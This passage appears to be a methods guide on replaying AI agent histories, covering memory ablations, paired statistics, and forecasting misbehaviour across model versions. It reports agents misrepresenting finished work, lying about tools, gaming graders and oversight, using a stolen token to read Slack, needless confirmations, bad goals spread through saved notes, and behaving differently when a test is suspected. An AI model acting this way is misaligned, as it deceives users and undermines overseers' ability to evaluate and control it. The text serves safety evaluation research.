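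In the same example, a replay can measure two effects. If the company keeps today's files and hides the note, it measures the direct effect, which is how much the note influences the agent now. The total effect also includes the changes the note has already caused in the repository. To measure that, the company has to branch before the agent wrote the note and replay the weeks that followed.

The total effect can be much larger. In *ChainSWE*, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, agents fix several bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt began from a correct copy, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier attempts. Even if the company deletes the notes and sees no improvement, the notes may have caused damage weeks earlier.

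### One turn or many

A replay can stop after the agent's next turn or continue for many turns. Williams and colleagues gained little from extra turns in their preliminary chat experiments. Stopping after one turn also gives a cleaner comparison, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* compares single decisions for this reason.

The result for chat need not hold for agents. An assistant that invents a fact usually does so within one reply. An agent can make a small change today that matters only when it builds on it next week. Small differences per turn can also add up. In an invented example, old notes raise the chance of misbehaviour from 0.1% to 0.3% per turn. The company would need a large sample to notice a difference of 0.2 percentage points. If the turns are independent, the chance of at least one bad turn in 200 is

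$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.997^{200} \approx 45\%$$

without and with the notes. Real turns aren't independent, since an agent that has misreported one test may keep defending the claim.

In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe, Min and colleagues (2026) restarted agents at 590 points where software had condensed their history, using either the new summary or a less condensed version. The study's score for the extra burden from the new summary rose from 0.13 after one action to 0.51 after five, so a test that stopped after one action would have shown a much smaller effect. Part of that rise may only reflect that five actions give more room for differences than one. Min and colleagues also didn't check whether the rebuilt states matched the originals.

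In longer replays, someone has to play the user. If a language model writes the user's replies, an effect of memory may partly reflect how that simulated user reacts. As a compromise, the company could replay one turn at every branching point and continue for a whole session in a small random subset. If the effect is about the same in both, the short replays are probably enough.

### A worked example

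In a hypothetical example, the company takes one branching point from each of 2,000 sessions and replays it twice, once with the agent's aged memory and once with the memory cleared.

| | Misbehaves with cleared memory | Behaves with cleared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves with aged memory | 20 | 40 |
| Behaves with aged memory | 15 | 1,925 |

The agent misbehaves in 3% of replays with aged memory and 1.75% with cleared memory. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 55 pairs in which the two replays differ. If memory made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, because chance is as likely to favour one condition as the other. With b = 40 and c = 15, the statistic is

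$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{25^2}{55} \approx 11.4$$

which gives a p-value just below 0.001. An exact calculation, which is preferable when few pairs differ, gives almost exactly 0.001. So a split this uneven would be very unlikely if memory made no difference.

The estimated effect is 25 extra cases in 2,000, or 1.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 2.0. The interval is more useful to the company than the p-value. If the company had decided beforehand to act only on a difference of at least 2 points, this result would probably not justify deleting the agent's notes.

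Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the noise from requests that tend to produce misbehaviour whatever is in memory. If the company treated the same results as two unrelated groups of 2,000, the p-value would be about 0.009.

One run per condition is enough here because the question is about the 2,000 sessions as a group. The table can't show that memory caused the misbehaviour in any particular pair among the 40. To show that, the company would have to rerun that pair's branching point many times in both conditions. If it runs every point several times, it should analyse the differences in rates rather than reduce each set of runs to a single yes or no.

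### Many branches from one session

McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent. Suppose the 2,000 branching points come from only 100 sessions, 20 from each. Branches from the same session share a user, a task and a set of notes, so when one goes wrong, the others are more likely to go wrong too.

In an extreme case, one session contains a bad note, and all 20 of its branches are among the 40 that misbehave only with aged memory. Without that session, the split is 20 to 15, the statistic falls to 0.7 and the p-value rises to about 0.4. The company would have mistaken the effect of one bad note for an effect of ageing.

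A common correction divides the statistic by the design effect, which measures how much the clustering inflates the uncertainty:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of branches per session, and ρ is the correlation between the aged-minus-cleared differences of two branches from the same session. With 20 branches and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, which lowers the statistic from 11.4 to 3.9 and raises the p-value to about 0.05. With a correlation of 0.2, the statistic is 2.4, the p-value is about 0.12, and the 2,000 pairs carry roughly as much information as 420 independent ones.

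The simplest remedy is to take fewer branches from more sessions. If the company has few sessions, it can calculate one average difference per session and test those averages. It would then have 100 data points, which accurately reflects how much evidence it has.

All the repository's sessions draw on the same growing set of notes, so even 2,000 of them can show only that this agent's notes are harmful. A claim about aged memory in general would need evidence from many agents with separate memories.

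### Experiments on long and inherited histories

Researchers have run such comparisons mostly in invented settings. The 2025 *Technical Report* on goal drift examined why agents in a simulated investment fund failed to return to their main goal of cutting emissions. The agents had first followed instructions to pursue a temporary goal for up to 32 steps.

To test whether length caused the drift, the researchers replaced the whole first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random text. This time drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour.

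The second test is weaker than it looks. An agent that copies gibberish can't call its tools, so it gets a bad score without adopting a wrong goal. Most of the correlations behind the explanation also weren't statistically significant, and the models date from 2024. The first test is more useful to the company because it shows that shortening a history is a poor way to isolate the effect of length.

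Changing the content of a history can greatly change an agent's behaviour, even if the length stays the same. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise, agents played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or exploit each other. When researchers replaced nearly all of 80 past rounds with invented records of cooperation, one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models changed less.

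In *Inherited Goal Drift*, the weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from its goal of maximising profit. Each newer model then took over for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, though they did not drift when they started fresh. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Some models seemed to recognise the right goal and invested new money correctly, but never sold the old shares. Someone running a replay would have missed this if they had checked only what the agent said about its goal.

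The researchers repeated the takeover with 10 random seeds, but every takeover continued the same recorded run by GPT-4o-mini, so this is again the problem of many branches from one session. The results show that this history can make other models drift, but not how many other histories would. The comparison with a fresh start also changes two things at once, because the inherited history contains drift and was written by another model. A takeover from a GPT-4o-mini run that hadn't drifted would separate the two effects.

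Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients by a fixed rule, the same type of takeover left notable drift only in Qwen3-235B. The researchers suggest that the simpler task made the right action clearer. A coding agent's job is probably closer to the fund, because it has many tools and many acceptable next steps.

Both studies also varied the original instruction in the system prompt. In the earlier study, telling the agents to pursue only their assigned goal significantly reduced drift under outside pressure for every model tested. In the later study, a prompt stating explicitly that existing shares were part of the budget fixed GPT-5-mini's behaviour but made little difference to most other models. To learn whether a reminder in week six helps, rather than a different system prompt, the company would have to insert one at the branching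 point.

### Bad goals carried by memory

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, studied whether saved notes can carry a bad goal from one session to the next. They used a prompt to make one agent misaligned and put it in a situation where it could save notes but couldn't act on its goal. They then gave the notes to a second agent, which had an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, in a situation where the harmful action was possible.

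The researchers built 20 scenarios and ran this pair of sessions eight times per model in each one. Across the ten models they could test fully, the second agent took the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent valued. When the first agent had a neutral prompt, the second never pursued the bad goal. This control is the most convincing part of the design, because the tasks, tools and freedom to write notes were the same as in the other runs.

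They also wrote a harmful note directly into memory and ran only the second session. For most models, the rate was close to the full experiment's. This insertion test, described earlier, shows that the note alone can be enough.

Time didn't reliably weaken the notes' effect. For ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers put up to 100 unrelated sessions between the writing of a note and the test of its effect. In eight of the ten, the memory grew substantially, and in five of those eight the harmful action stayed almost as common as at the start. In one case the effect disappeared after an agent in a later session recognised the note as malicious and saved a warning about it. So the company shouldn't assume that a bad note from week two has faded by week six. It also shouldn't judge a note by its age alone, since a later note can reverse its effect.

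The most important result for designing a cleared-memory condition is that agents can use files as memory. Das and colleagues removed the memory tool but let files persist between sessions. Many agents wrote the goal to a file instead, and the harmful action still occurred in 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same combinations with memory. If the company deletes the official notes but leaves a handover document that the agent wrote, it hasn't cleared the memory. The company needs a record of which files the agent created, so that it can remove those that serve as notes and keep those that are part of the software.

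The percentages are weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary deployments. The researchers wanted to show that it can happen, so they searched for prompts that produced it and arranged the opportunity to act. They also count a combination as a success if any of its eight runs succeeds. A combination that produces the behaviour in 5% of runs would count as a success about a third of the time, so the average rates are a better guide to frequency.

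### Histories that another model wrote

In a replay, turns written by another model appear in the new model's context as its own. They can change its behaviour, and it may detect that it didn't write them.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to replies falsely presented as their own. They asked models simple preference questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. In one version of the test, they inserted an earlier reply in which the model had supposedly chosen the other option, then asked for its final answer. They recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference and whether it attributed the reply to someone else when asked.

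One of these reactions often occurred without the other. In 28% of cases with an inserted earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the reply as foreign. In 4%, it identified the reply as foreign but went along with it. So the company can't tell whether a foreign history has affected the model just by asking whether it noticed one. Further tests suggested that an unfamiliar style mainly affects whether a model notices, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affects whether it resists.

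*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also reports that models recognise and react to their own output. In its detection test, the model was told there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. This measures what a model can do when it is looking for text it didn't write. In a replay nobody tells it to look, so it will probably mention such text less often.

The evidence from agent work is less clear. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an assistant had already begun to do something seriously wrong. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written the earlier turns in 88% of cases. The researchers had no examples of the model producing such behaviour itself, so they couldn't tell how often it recognised that the turns weren't its own and how often it was refusing to admit to bad behaviour. Kirk and colleagues (2026) later developed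 a similar test in a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own work from other models' quite well on ordinary coding transcripts, but did little better than guessing on chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Some models were more likely to say they had written a transcript if the task had succeeded, so a model's answer about authorship is partly a judgment about quality.

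Some of the clues came from Inspect, the evaluation framework in the study, which added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them changed the results substantially. The company should compare the exact request that its replay sends to the model with one from live use and remove any stray formatting, though it can't fully remove an old model's style.

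Models can also respond differently to the same text depending on how its source is labeled. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that showed models the same wrong claim either as their own earlier thought or as something from a user, a tool or memory. The models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly when it was labeled as coming from outside. A replay should therefore keep each piece of history in the role it had in the recording. For example, moving an old summary from the agent's own turns into a user message may make the agent more critical of it.

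Some of this cancels out in a counterfactual replay. If the new model runs both conditions, both contain mostly foreign text, and a constant effect of that text disappears when the company subtracts one rate from the other. Less cancels when the change removes foreign text. Only the aged-memory condition contains weeks of notes by the old model, so a difference between it and the cleared condition could come from the notes' content or from the fact that another model wrote them.

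The best check is to run the same pairs with the original model, if it is still available. If aged notes increase false reports for both models, the increase is unlikely to come from the new model reading notes that another model wrote. If only the new model is affected, the company can replay the pairs after having that model rewrite the notes in its own words and checking that their content hasn't changed.

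Whether foreign authorship is an error depends on the question. A company that wants to know how a model behaves after six weeks of its own work should avoid it. But after an upgrade, the new model does inherit the old one's notes, and Das and colleagues found that this can affect behavior. In one of their scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol took the harmful action in 2 of 8 runs when the notes came from its own earlier session, and in all 8 when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written them.

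## Comparing model versions on the same histories

A replay can also keep the history the same and change the model. If the developer of the company's model releases a new version that is supposed to give fewer false test reports, the company can restart September's sessions with both versions and count the false reports from each.

In this checkpoint comparison, both versions need the same scaffold, sandbox and grader. Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X continuing histories recorded from model Y. In that notation, the estimated effect of an upgrade on the rate of some behaviour is

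$$r(\text{new} \to \text{old}) - r(\text{old} \to \text{old})$$

As in a counterfactual replay, the second term needs new runs of the old model rather than its recorded behaviour.

The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the old model continues its own work and the new one continues another model's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, describes a partial remedy for coding agents. The prefixes came from work by both GPT-5.4 and an unfinished version of GPT-5.5, and both models continued all of them. The company could mix its prefixes the same way once a few engineers have used the new version for a while.

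### Releases and training checkpoints

Comparing two releases shows whether an upgrade makes a behaviour more common, but rarely why, because releases differ in their training data, methods and much else. A developer can learn more about causes by comparing checkpoints from a single training run, which can show when a trait appeared.

Suppose the developer saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, and the batch of faulty code entered training at step 3,000. The developer runs each checkpoint from the same prefixes and plots the rate of false reports. If the rate had already risen by step 2,500, the batch can't have started the problem. If the rise begins between steps 3,000 and 3,500, the batch may have caused it, but so may anything else in those 500 steps. The developer could then restart training from step 3,000 without the batch and see whether the rate still rises.

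The checkpoint where a trait first appears can be a misleading guide to when the trait emerged in training. An early checkpoint may misbehave less only because it can't do the task, as with a model organism that has lost competence. A trait that grows steadily can also seem to appear suddenly if its early cases are too rare to show up in the sample. With 1,000 prefixes, a checkpoint that misbehaves 0.02% of the time has about an 80% chance of producing no cases, while one that misbehaves 0.5% of the time will produce about five on average.

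OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks several traits during training, using evaluations and training tasks rather than recorded deployments. Metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rose slightly over training, though the amount varied between datasets. Astra's ability to control its own written reasoning also rose, especially during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models.

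The card also plots oversight gaming, in which a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test. That curve covers only runs that graders judged well behaved, and the share of such runs changed during training. Part of any rise or fall could therefore come from a change in which runs qualify. The length of the models' reasoning may also have changed during training, although the requested effort stayed the same. A developer could avoid the selection problem by replaying fixed prefixes and counting every run, but reasoning length could still vary.

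### OpenAI's study of four releases

Williams and colleagues tested how well a comparison between releases predicts real behaviour. They used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. Each later model continued conversations from its predecessor, so the four deployments gave three sets of forecasts. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, meaning the researchers fixed them before looking at the real outcomes.

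Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine concerned misalignment or evaluation awareness, such as lying about tools. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last response in each conversation, using the same instructions for replays and real traffic. An accurate forecast therefore means that replay predicted what the grader would flag, including its mistakes.

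Across the 60 pairs of model and behaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure makes the forecasts look better than they were, because some behaviours are around a hundred times as common as others, and any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that each behaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2.

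### Forecasting the direction of change

A more useful test is whether replay correctly predicts which behaviours will become more common and which less. Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier OpenAI models misbehave. That set has scores for nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three upgrades. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

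Part of that margin comes from one category, extremism. No model produced extremist content in response to the challenging prompts. The prompt set therefore made three predictions of no change, all counted as wrong. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Extremism was also so rare that GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 reflects only about four cases.

In the 14 comparisons where the rate changed by less, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. This probably matters little, since a behaviour that becomes 10% more common seldom changes a decision.

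The bigger difficulty is that a company deciding whether to upgrade has only the replay's forecasts of which rates will change. On the published rates, replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The direction was right in 10 of those 12, and the real change was also that large in 7. A large forecast change is therefore worth investigating, but some will be false alarms.

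### Forecasting the rates

The rates themselves are harder to predict. The table gives rates for seven of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. The last two columns show the factor by which each prediction was too high or too low.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of replay | Error of "same as GPT-5.2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
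| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

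These errors use the same factor as the WildChat comparison, which Williams and colleagues call symmetric multiplicative error. For calculator hacking, the pretended searches described earlier, it is

$$\max\left(\frac{1.7}{35.2},\ \frac{35.2}{1.7}\right) \approx 21$$

A count of zero would make the factor infinite, so the researchers add half a case to every count and one response to every total. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all forecasts, and the largest errors are about ten times that.

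The factor is easy to understand but awkward for statistical tests, so the researchers preregistered a different score for those. Binomial negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast was right:

$$L(p) = -\big[K \ln p + (N - K)\ln(1 - p)\big]$$

Here p is the forecast rate, N the number of responses and K the number that showed the behaviour. Lower is better. With 35.2 cases of calculator hacking in 100,000 responses, the replay forecast scores

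$$L(0.000017) = -\big[35.2 \ln(0.000017) + 99{,}964.8 \ln(0.999983)\big] \approx 388$$

A forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2's rate scores about 332, and a perfect forecast would have scored 315. Replay did about 56 points worse than the no-change forecast.

The results did not support the first preregistered hypothesis, that replay would beat that assumption on average. Replay scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its mean score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

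This score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. Replay underestimated extremism by a factor of 3.5 and fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5. Compared with perfect forecasts, it lost about 2.5 points per 100,000 responses on extremism and about 105 on fabricated facts, because fabricated facts are much more common. As a result, three behaviours largely decided the test. Compared with assuming no change, replay lost 100 points on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, and gained 97 on lying about tools. Its gains and losses on the other 17 behaviours nearly cancelled out.

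I think replay can still be useful for forecasting. Assuming no change works well when little changes, as with many behaviours between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it can never give warning of a change. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay had a smaller error factor than assuming no change did in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 for the rest.

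A sensible compromise for the company is to keep the old rate as its forecast unless replay shows a clear change. The behaviour closest to a false test report is misrepresenting whether work is complete. Its rate barely changed, and the old rate was a better forecast than replay.

The second hypothesis was that replay would predict rates better than Challenging Prompts. Those prompts say little about frequency by themselves. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the challenging harassment prompts, but produced harassment in only 0.06% of real responses. To convert one figure into the other, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

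$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where x is the share of unsafe answers to the challenging prompts and q the real rate. Each line rests on three earlier models, which is very few for estimating two numbers. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4 and replay had forecast 12.0.

Replay scored better in 6 of the 9 categories (p = 0.047). The test assumes that, if neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The nine differences have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. Replay would have done at least as well as it did in 24 of them, which gives the p-value of 24/512.

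### An amended preregistration

Preregistration means publishing predictions and planned tests before seeing the outcomes, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. Williams and colleagues did this on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release, they made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same behaviours, hypotheses and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

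They then found two errors. One was in the code that produced the Challenging Prompts estimates, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

| Version of the analysis | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
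| Forecasts of 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After both corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

One common behaviour, the copying error, accounts for essentially all of the change from 0.20 to 0.66 in the first test.

The corrected p-value for the second test is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory. A confirmatory test requires researchers to settle every step before they see the outcomes, and they changed the baseline afterwards. Both corrections went against their own method, so there is no sign of cherry-picking. Still, researchers who look for mistakes after seeing a result may look harder, or stop sooner, depending on what they find, and the p-value doesn't account for this.

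I'd put more weight on the first row of the table, because those are the only forecasts that someone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 could have had. They were not clearly better than either baseline. The April forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes but too late for that decision, so they show only what the improved method could have done.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real one, or because users bring different requests to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release.

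| Comparison | What differs | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.4 against GPT-5.4's real traffic | The environment | Environment error |
| 5.4 → 5.2 against 5.4 → 5.4 | The conversations | Prefix error |
| 5.4 → 5.2 against GPT-5.4's real traffic | Both | Full forecast error |

As plain ratios, the first two multiply to give the third:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

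where r(5.4) is the real rate. They can also cancel. In an invented example, the real rate is 20 per 100,000, the model shows 10 when it replays its own conversations, and it shows 18 on the old ones. The environment halves the rate, the old conversations raise it by a factor of 1.8, and the forecast is only 10% too low. That forecast looks excellent and is mostly luck.

In the real data, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was response-sampling software that differed from what ChatGPT used, and they have since fixed this. It is encouraging that the environment caused these errors, because engineers can repair it, whereas nobody can collect future requests in advance.

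Before an upgrade, the company can't run this whole analysis, because the new version has no real traffic yet. But it can still check the old version against its own record, as described earlier. If the sandbox shows only two-thirds of the real false reports, the company could scale up the forecast for the new version:

$$\text{adjusted forecast} = r(\text{new} \to \text{old}) \times \frac{r(\text{old})}{r(\text{old} \to \text{old})}$$

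This assumes that the sandbox distorts both versions equally, which is often wrong. The published rates allow a rough check. Replays of GPT-5.2 showed 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the forecast for GPT-5.4 by that ratio raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real 63.4. The same adjustment clearly improves the forecasts for four of the nine kinds of disallowed content but clearly worsens two. The company should probably report both the original and adjusted forecasts and be wary when they lead to different decisions.

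### Changes within a single deployment

Suppose the company skips the replay and just watches its agent. The rate of false reports rises from 2% in the last week of the old version to 3% in the first week of the new one. The company can't tell whether the new weights caused the increase without knowing how much the rate was already changing.

In ChatGPT, rates often changed more within one deployment than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues found this at the median, using weekly rates and excluding GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. Differences between deployments exceeded those within a deployment only among the largest changes, above the 75th percentile.

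If the old version's weekly rates ranged from 1.5% to 3.2%, a rise from 2% to 3% with the new version is very little evidence that it is worse. A rise to 10% would be much stronger evidence.

Changes in what users asked for and OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may each explain some of the movement in ChatGPT, and some of it must be chance. GPT-5.2's sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week and not at all in some others.

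Comparing checkpoints makes it much easier to attribute a change to the weights, because both versions get the same requests. The company should take prefixes from several weeks and compare the versions separately in each. If the new version gives more false reports than the old one in every week, the weights are probably responsible. If it gives more only in sessions after the company connected the issue tracker, the cause is more likely how the new version handles that tool. When the upgrade also changes the scaffold, the company can run each version in each scaffold to separate the two effects.

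### Forecasts in later system cards

In April 2026, OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 based on GPT-5.4's conversations. For example, it expected about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses to violate its harassment policy before other safeguards were applied. It called the method experimental and said that some estimates had significant biases.

We can't tell how accurate those estimates were. By July the company had changed its replay software so much that a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates was not feasible, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). This seems avoidable, because a company that improves its grader or sandbox after making a forecast can keep the old version and run it once more on real traffic.

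For GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the next family, OpenAI compared two replays on GPT-5.5's conversations. It expected roughly the same amount of disallowed content overall, about 40% more sexual content, and about 30% fewer cases of misrepresenting whether work was complete. It used a significance threshold of p < 0.1 and didn't correct for the number of behaviours it tested, so with about 20 behaviours, one or two could pass by chance.

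OpenAI also checked its environment in the way that is possible before release, by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. The replays of Sol showed no calculator hacking, but this is weak evidence that the behaviour has gone, because the earlier forecast was 21 times too low. The newer software may detect it better, however.

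The cards also compare coding agents on OpenAI's internal work, which is closer to the repository. The grader there rates severity from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

OpenAI found level 3 behaviour in 0.01% of replays for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and slightly more low-severity misbehaviour for GPT-5.5. To explain the difference, it grouped the flagged runs by the user's situation and the agent's action. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code to change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. This breakdown is more useful than a single rate because the company could write an instruction against each of these behaviours.

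These comparisons are less reliable for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described to the grader. OpenAI tested this by removing the description of a known category from the grader's instructions. The grader still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as at least level 2, but fewer than half as level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at level 3 and above, so they could miss a new kind of misbehaviour in a new model.

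OpenAI forecast that Sol would take more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and it saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use of Sol. This is the best sign so far that such forecasts work for agents, but the card describes the agreement only in words. Some of the prefixes also came from internal use of an unfinished version of Sol, which gave the forecast an advantage that a company without early access wouldn't have.

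The comparison for GPT-6 Astra, in September, used 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI replayed each with both Sol and Astra, and the grader flagged 73 of Sol's runs at level 3 or above and 34 of Astra's. The card doesn't say how many tasks led to a flag for both models. If none did, McNemar's statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(73 - 34)^2}{73 + 34} \approx 14.2$$

with a p-value of about 0.0002. Any overlap would make the denominator smaller and the evidence stronger, although many tasks from the same employee or project would weaken it. Astra's reasoning also showed signs of evaluation awareness more often than Sol's, so it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Leaving out tasks where either model showed such signs did not shrink the gap.

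Astra improved on Sol overall, but it received more flags for searching for credentials. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A company whose agent works on systems that contain production passwords might reasonably care more about the increase in credential searches than about the overall improvement.

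Rates from different cards shouldn't be compared directly. GPT-5.5's level 3 rate was 0.01% in its own card, and Sol's was 0.135% in Astra's. This thirteenfold difference may not reflect a real increase between versions, because the tasks were different, the severity levels were not directly comparable, and by September OpenAI was tracking 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6. Whenever OpenAI tests a new version, it should rerun the old one on the same prefixes with the current grader, even if it measured the old one only a few months before.

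## Checking whether the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's replays, but its reasoning also showed more signs that it suspected a test, which may explain some of the improvement. Evaluation awareness can also affect any comparison between laboratory prompts and replays. A model that recognises the prompts as a test but takes the replays for real work may behave differently for that reason alone.

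In the invented example from earlier, an organism misbehaved in 30% of synthetic prompts and 6% of replayed histories. Suppose it misbehaves 30% of the time when it thinks it is in a test, perhaps because nothing there has consequences, and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of the synthetic prompts as tests but takes only 5% of the replays for tests, the expected rates are

$$0.99 \times 30\% + 0.01 \times 5\% \approx 29.8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05 \times 30\% + 0.95 \times 5\% \approx 6.3\%$$

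These rates nearly match those in the example. The company would wrongly conclude that weeks of real work suppress the trait, when the histories only made the situation look real. The matched control doesn't solve this, because it has no planted trait that suspicion could trigger.

The opposite error is also possible. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will look safe on synthetic prompts, and its misbehaviour in replays will look like drift.

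Comparing two replays is safer, but the difference between them can itself make one look like a test. For example, a replay might look staged if the agent has no notes in a repository full of its own old commits, while the same replay with the notes would not.

### Suspicion from the task and from the environment

Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, and a replay has to treat the two differently. For example, a request to make an AI model less likely to report wrongdoing may look like a test in any software environment. A tool that returns impossible file sizes looks fake whatever the task is.

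Souly and colleagues point out that if a task from real work makes the model suspect it is being tested, the same task would raise the same suspicion in deployment. A test with the same mix of tasks as deployment therefore still represents deployment fairly, so the company should keep its odd September requests in the sample.

A model can mistake real sessions for tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how real various transcripts looked, and it confidently labelled some genuine Claude Code sessions as tests. When it compared pairs of genuine transcripts, it tended to pick the chats with harmful requests as the tests. So the company should aim for the same level of suspicion in replays as in live use, which won't be zero.

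Suspicion caused by the environment is an error to remove. When a judge correctly identified staged coding sessions in a study by Kissane and colleagues, it often called them "too clean" and also cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure. Giving the staging model real codebases, system prompts and tool definitions made these complaints rarer but slightly increased complaints about inconsistent tool results. A replay already has a real codebase and a real user's messages, so its main weakness here is probably inconsistent results from simulated tools.

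### Spoken suspicion and the ability to tell

A model may write in its reasoning that a situation looks like a test. It may also not mention this but answer correctly when asked whether the situation is a test. Researchers measure the two separately.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken suspicion | A grader searches the model's reasoning and output for mentions of a test | Misses suspicion that the model doesn't express |
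| Direct question | A model reads one transcript and says whether it was a test | Depends on the wording and on how readily the model says yes |
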